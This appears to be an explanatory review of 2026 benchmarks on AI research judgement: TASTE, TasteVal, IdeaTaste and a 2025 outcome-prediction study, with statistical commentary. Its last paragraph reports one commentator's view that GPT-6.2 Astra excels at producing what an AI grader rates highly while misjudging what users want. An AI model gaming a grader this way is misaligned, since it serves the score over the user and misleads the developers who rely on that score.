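Tetlock wondered what expertise means when experts disagree, and the same problem arises in choosing research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

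In 17% of the disagreements someone had misread the proposal, in 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Researchers can clear up a misreading by talking, but they would have to run the experiment to find out whose expectation was right.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was very confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with 77% of these labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other 18 models did no better than chance. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

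With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score almost 60% on average, so Fable 5's result on its own is weak evidence of any skill. The gap between 60% and 77% is more convincing, at about two and a half standard errors, but this overstates the certainty because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

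The labels also contain mistakes. If two researchers each have the same chance q of recognising the better proposal, and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

Some of the models' errors look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also rated proposals higher for answering the question that had prompted them, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs, a gain of about three pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* adds that neither side had much chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and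 Fable 5 wrote few tokens and couldn't search the web.

### Which experiment to run next

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well a model chooses experiments for a given problem. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data or predicting people's preferences. The model described an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent ran it on one graphics processor, and the model used the result to design the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time. The human baseline on each task was the best attempt among 24 recruited experts, who had the same coding agent and budget.

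The main measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

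Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress within an attempt slows down. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.9 after 20 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, but it finishes only 10% higher. Saving 20 hours would help a laboratory that is short of processors, but one that wants the best possible result would gain much less.

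In TasteVal, a model chose experiments better than experts did, whereas in TASTE the models could barely judge proposals. The main difference seems to be feedback. In TasteVal, a model learns the result of each experiment within hours and can recover from a bad choice, and its final score is a measured outcome. In TASTE, it makes one choice without learning how the research would have gone, and has to match the opinion of a researcher who also doesn't know how it would have gone.

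Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation. On four tasks they withheld the scoring method and the data the models normally used to check their progress, so the models had to guess what counted as success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are in the direction Kahneman and Klein would expect, but with only four tasks, either could be due to chance. The experts had worked with full information, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked this information.

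The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results. Nobody told either model how to measure success, so the newer model's approach is an improvement in judgement itself.

Other parts of judgement improved less. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. Assuming that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models had closed half of the gap between those two errors and were improving by only about 0.05 a year. The strongest people began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1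 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea, meaning a component absent from the published literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so this is not evidence that people were more original within 40 hours. It does suggest that TasteVal mostly rewards skilful use of known methods.

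*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines an earlier step, the research ideas themselves. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by language models with papers by human researchers in four areas of computer science, and finds that the models fall well short. They often found the same general directions as the researchers but did worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Because the benchmark rewards resemblance to human work, it could penalise a good idea that everyone else had missed. But experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them also gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that no human paper shared.

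### Longer reasoning on judgement tasks

On TASTE, Fable 5 agreed with 48% of the labels at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, agreement rose from 46% to 58%. It was the only model to improve in both formats. The 12-point difference is about 11 pairs, and both formats used the same proposals, so the second result only partly confirms the first.

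Metaculus ran two models on its shared prompt at both default and high reasoning settings:

| Model | Default reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

The scores are relative to the other bots, and higher is better. Both models scored 2 to 3 points higher with longer reasoning, but each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so this is modest evidence that longer reasoning improved the forecasts. On HealthBench, by contrast, the curves were flat.

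TasteVal gives better evidence because Jaffe and Sherburn tested one model at four levels of reasoning. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose at every level. At the highest level, software kept the model working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary maximum setting, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be nil. The highest level also raised the total cost by 53%.

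The extra thinking brought Opus 5.0 close to Opus 5.5, but at a total cost 42% higher than the newer model's. Anyone with access to both could therefore get good experiments for less money from Opus 5.5, the better-trained model. By Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the extra thinking was worth about six weeks of progress in new models.

### Training aimed at research judgement

If the models lack feedback, a developer could supply it from past research. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from published papers, along with results showing which idea in each pair had worked better. With software that looked up related papers, the trained model picked the better idea in 77% of new pairs, while models without this training, such as o3, did no better than guessing.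 On a set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

The result suggests that models can be trained to make this kind of judgement, even though the untrained models failed at it. It applies to ideas that were good enough for someone to test and publish, and that had a clear measure of which one did better. Many proposals in TASTE have no such measure. Baig and colleagues note that other work scores research taste by citations, which are plentiful but reward popularity, and a model trained on them might learn to recognise fashionable work.

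Training can also improve one kind of judgement while another gets worse. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business and is scored on the money it makes. Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 better aligned than earlier Claude models. Some of the lost profit may therefore come from scruples rather than bad decisions, and the score doesn't separate the two.

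Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees a similar split in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in the title of Wang's rerun. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but a developer who trains a model on a grader's scores does risk the problem that Gao and colleagues measured when they selected answers with an imperfect scorer.
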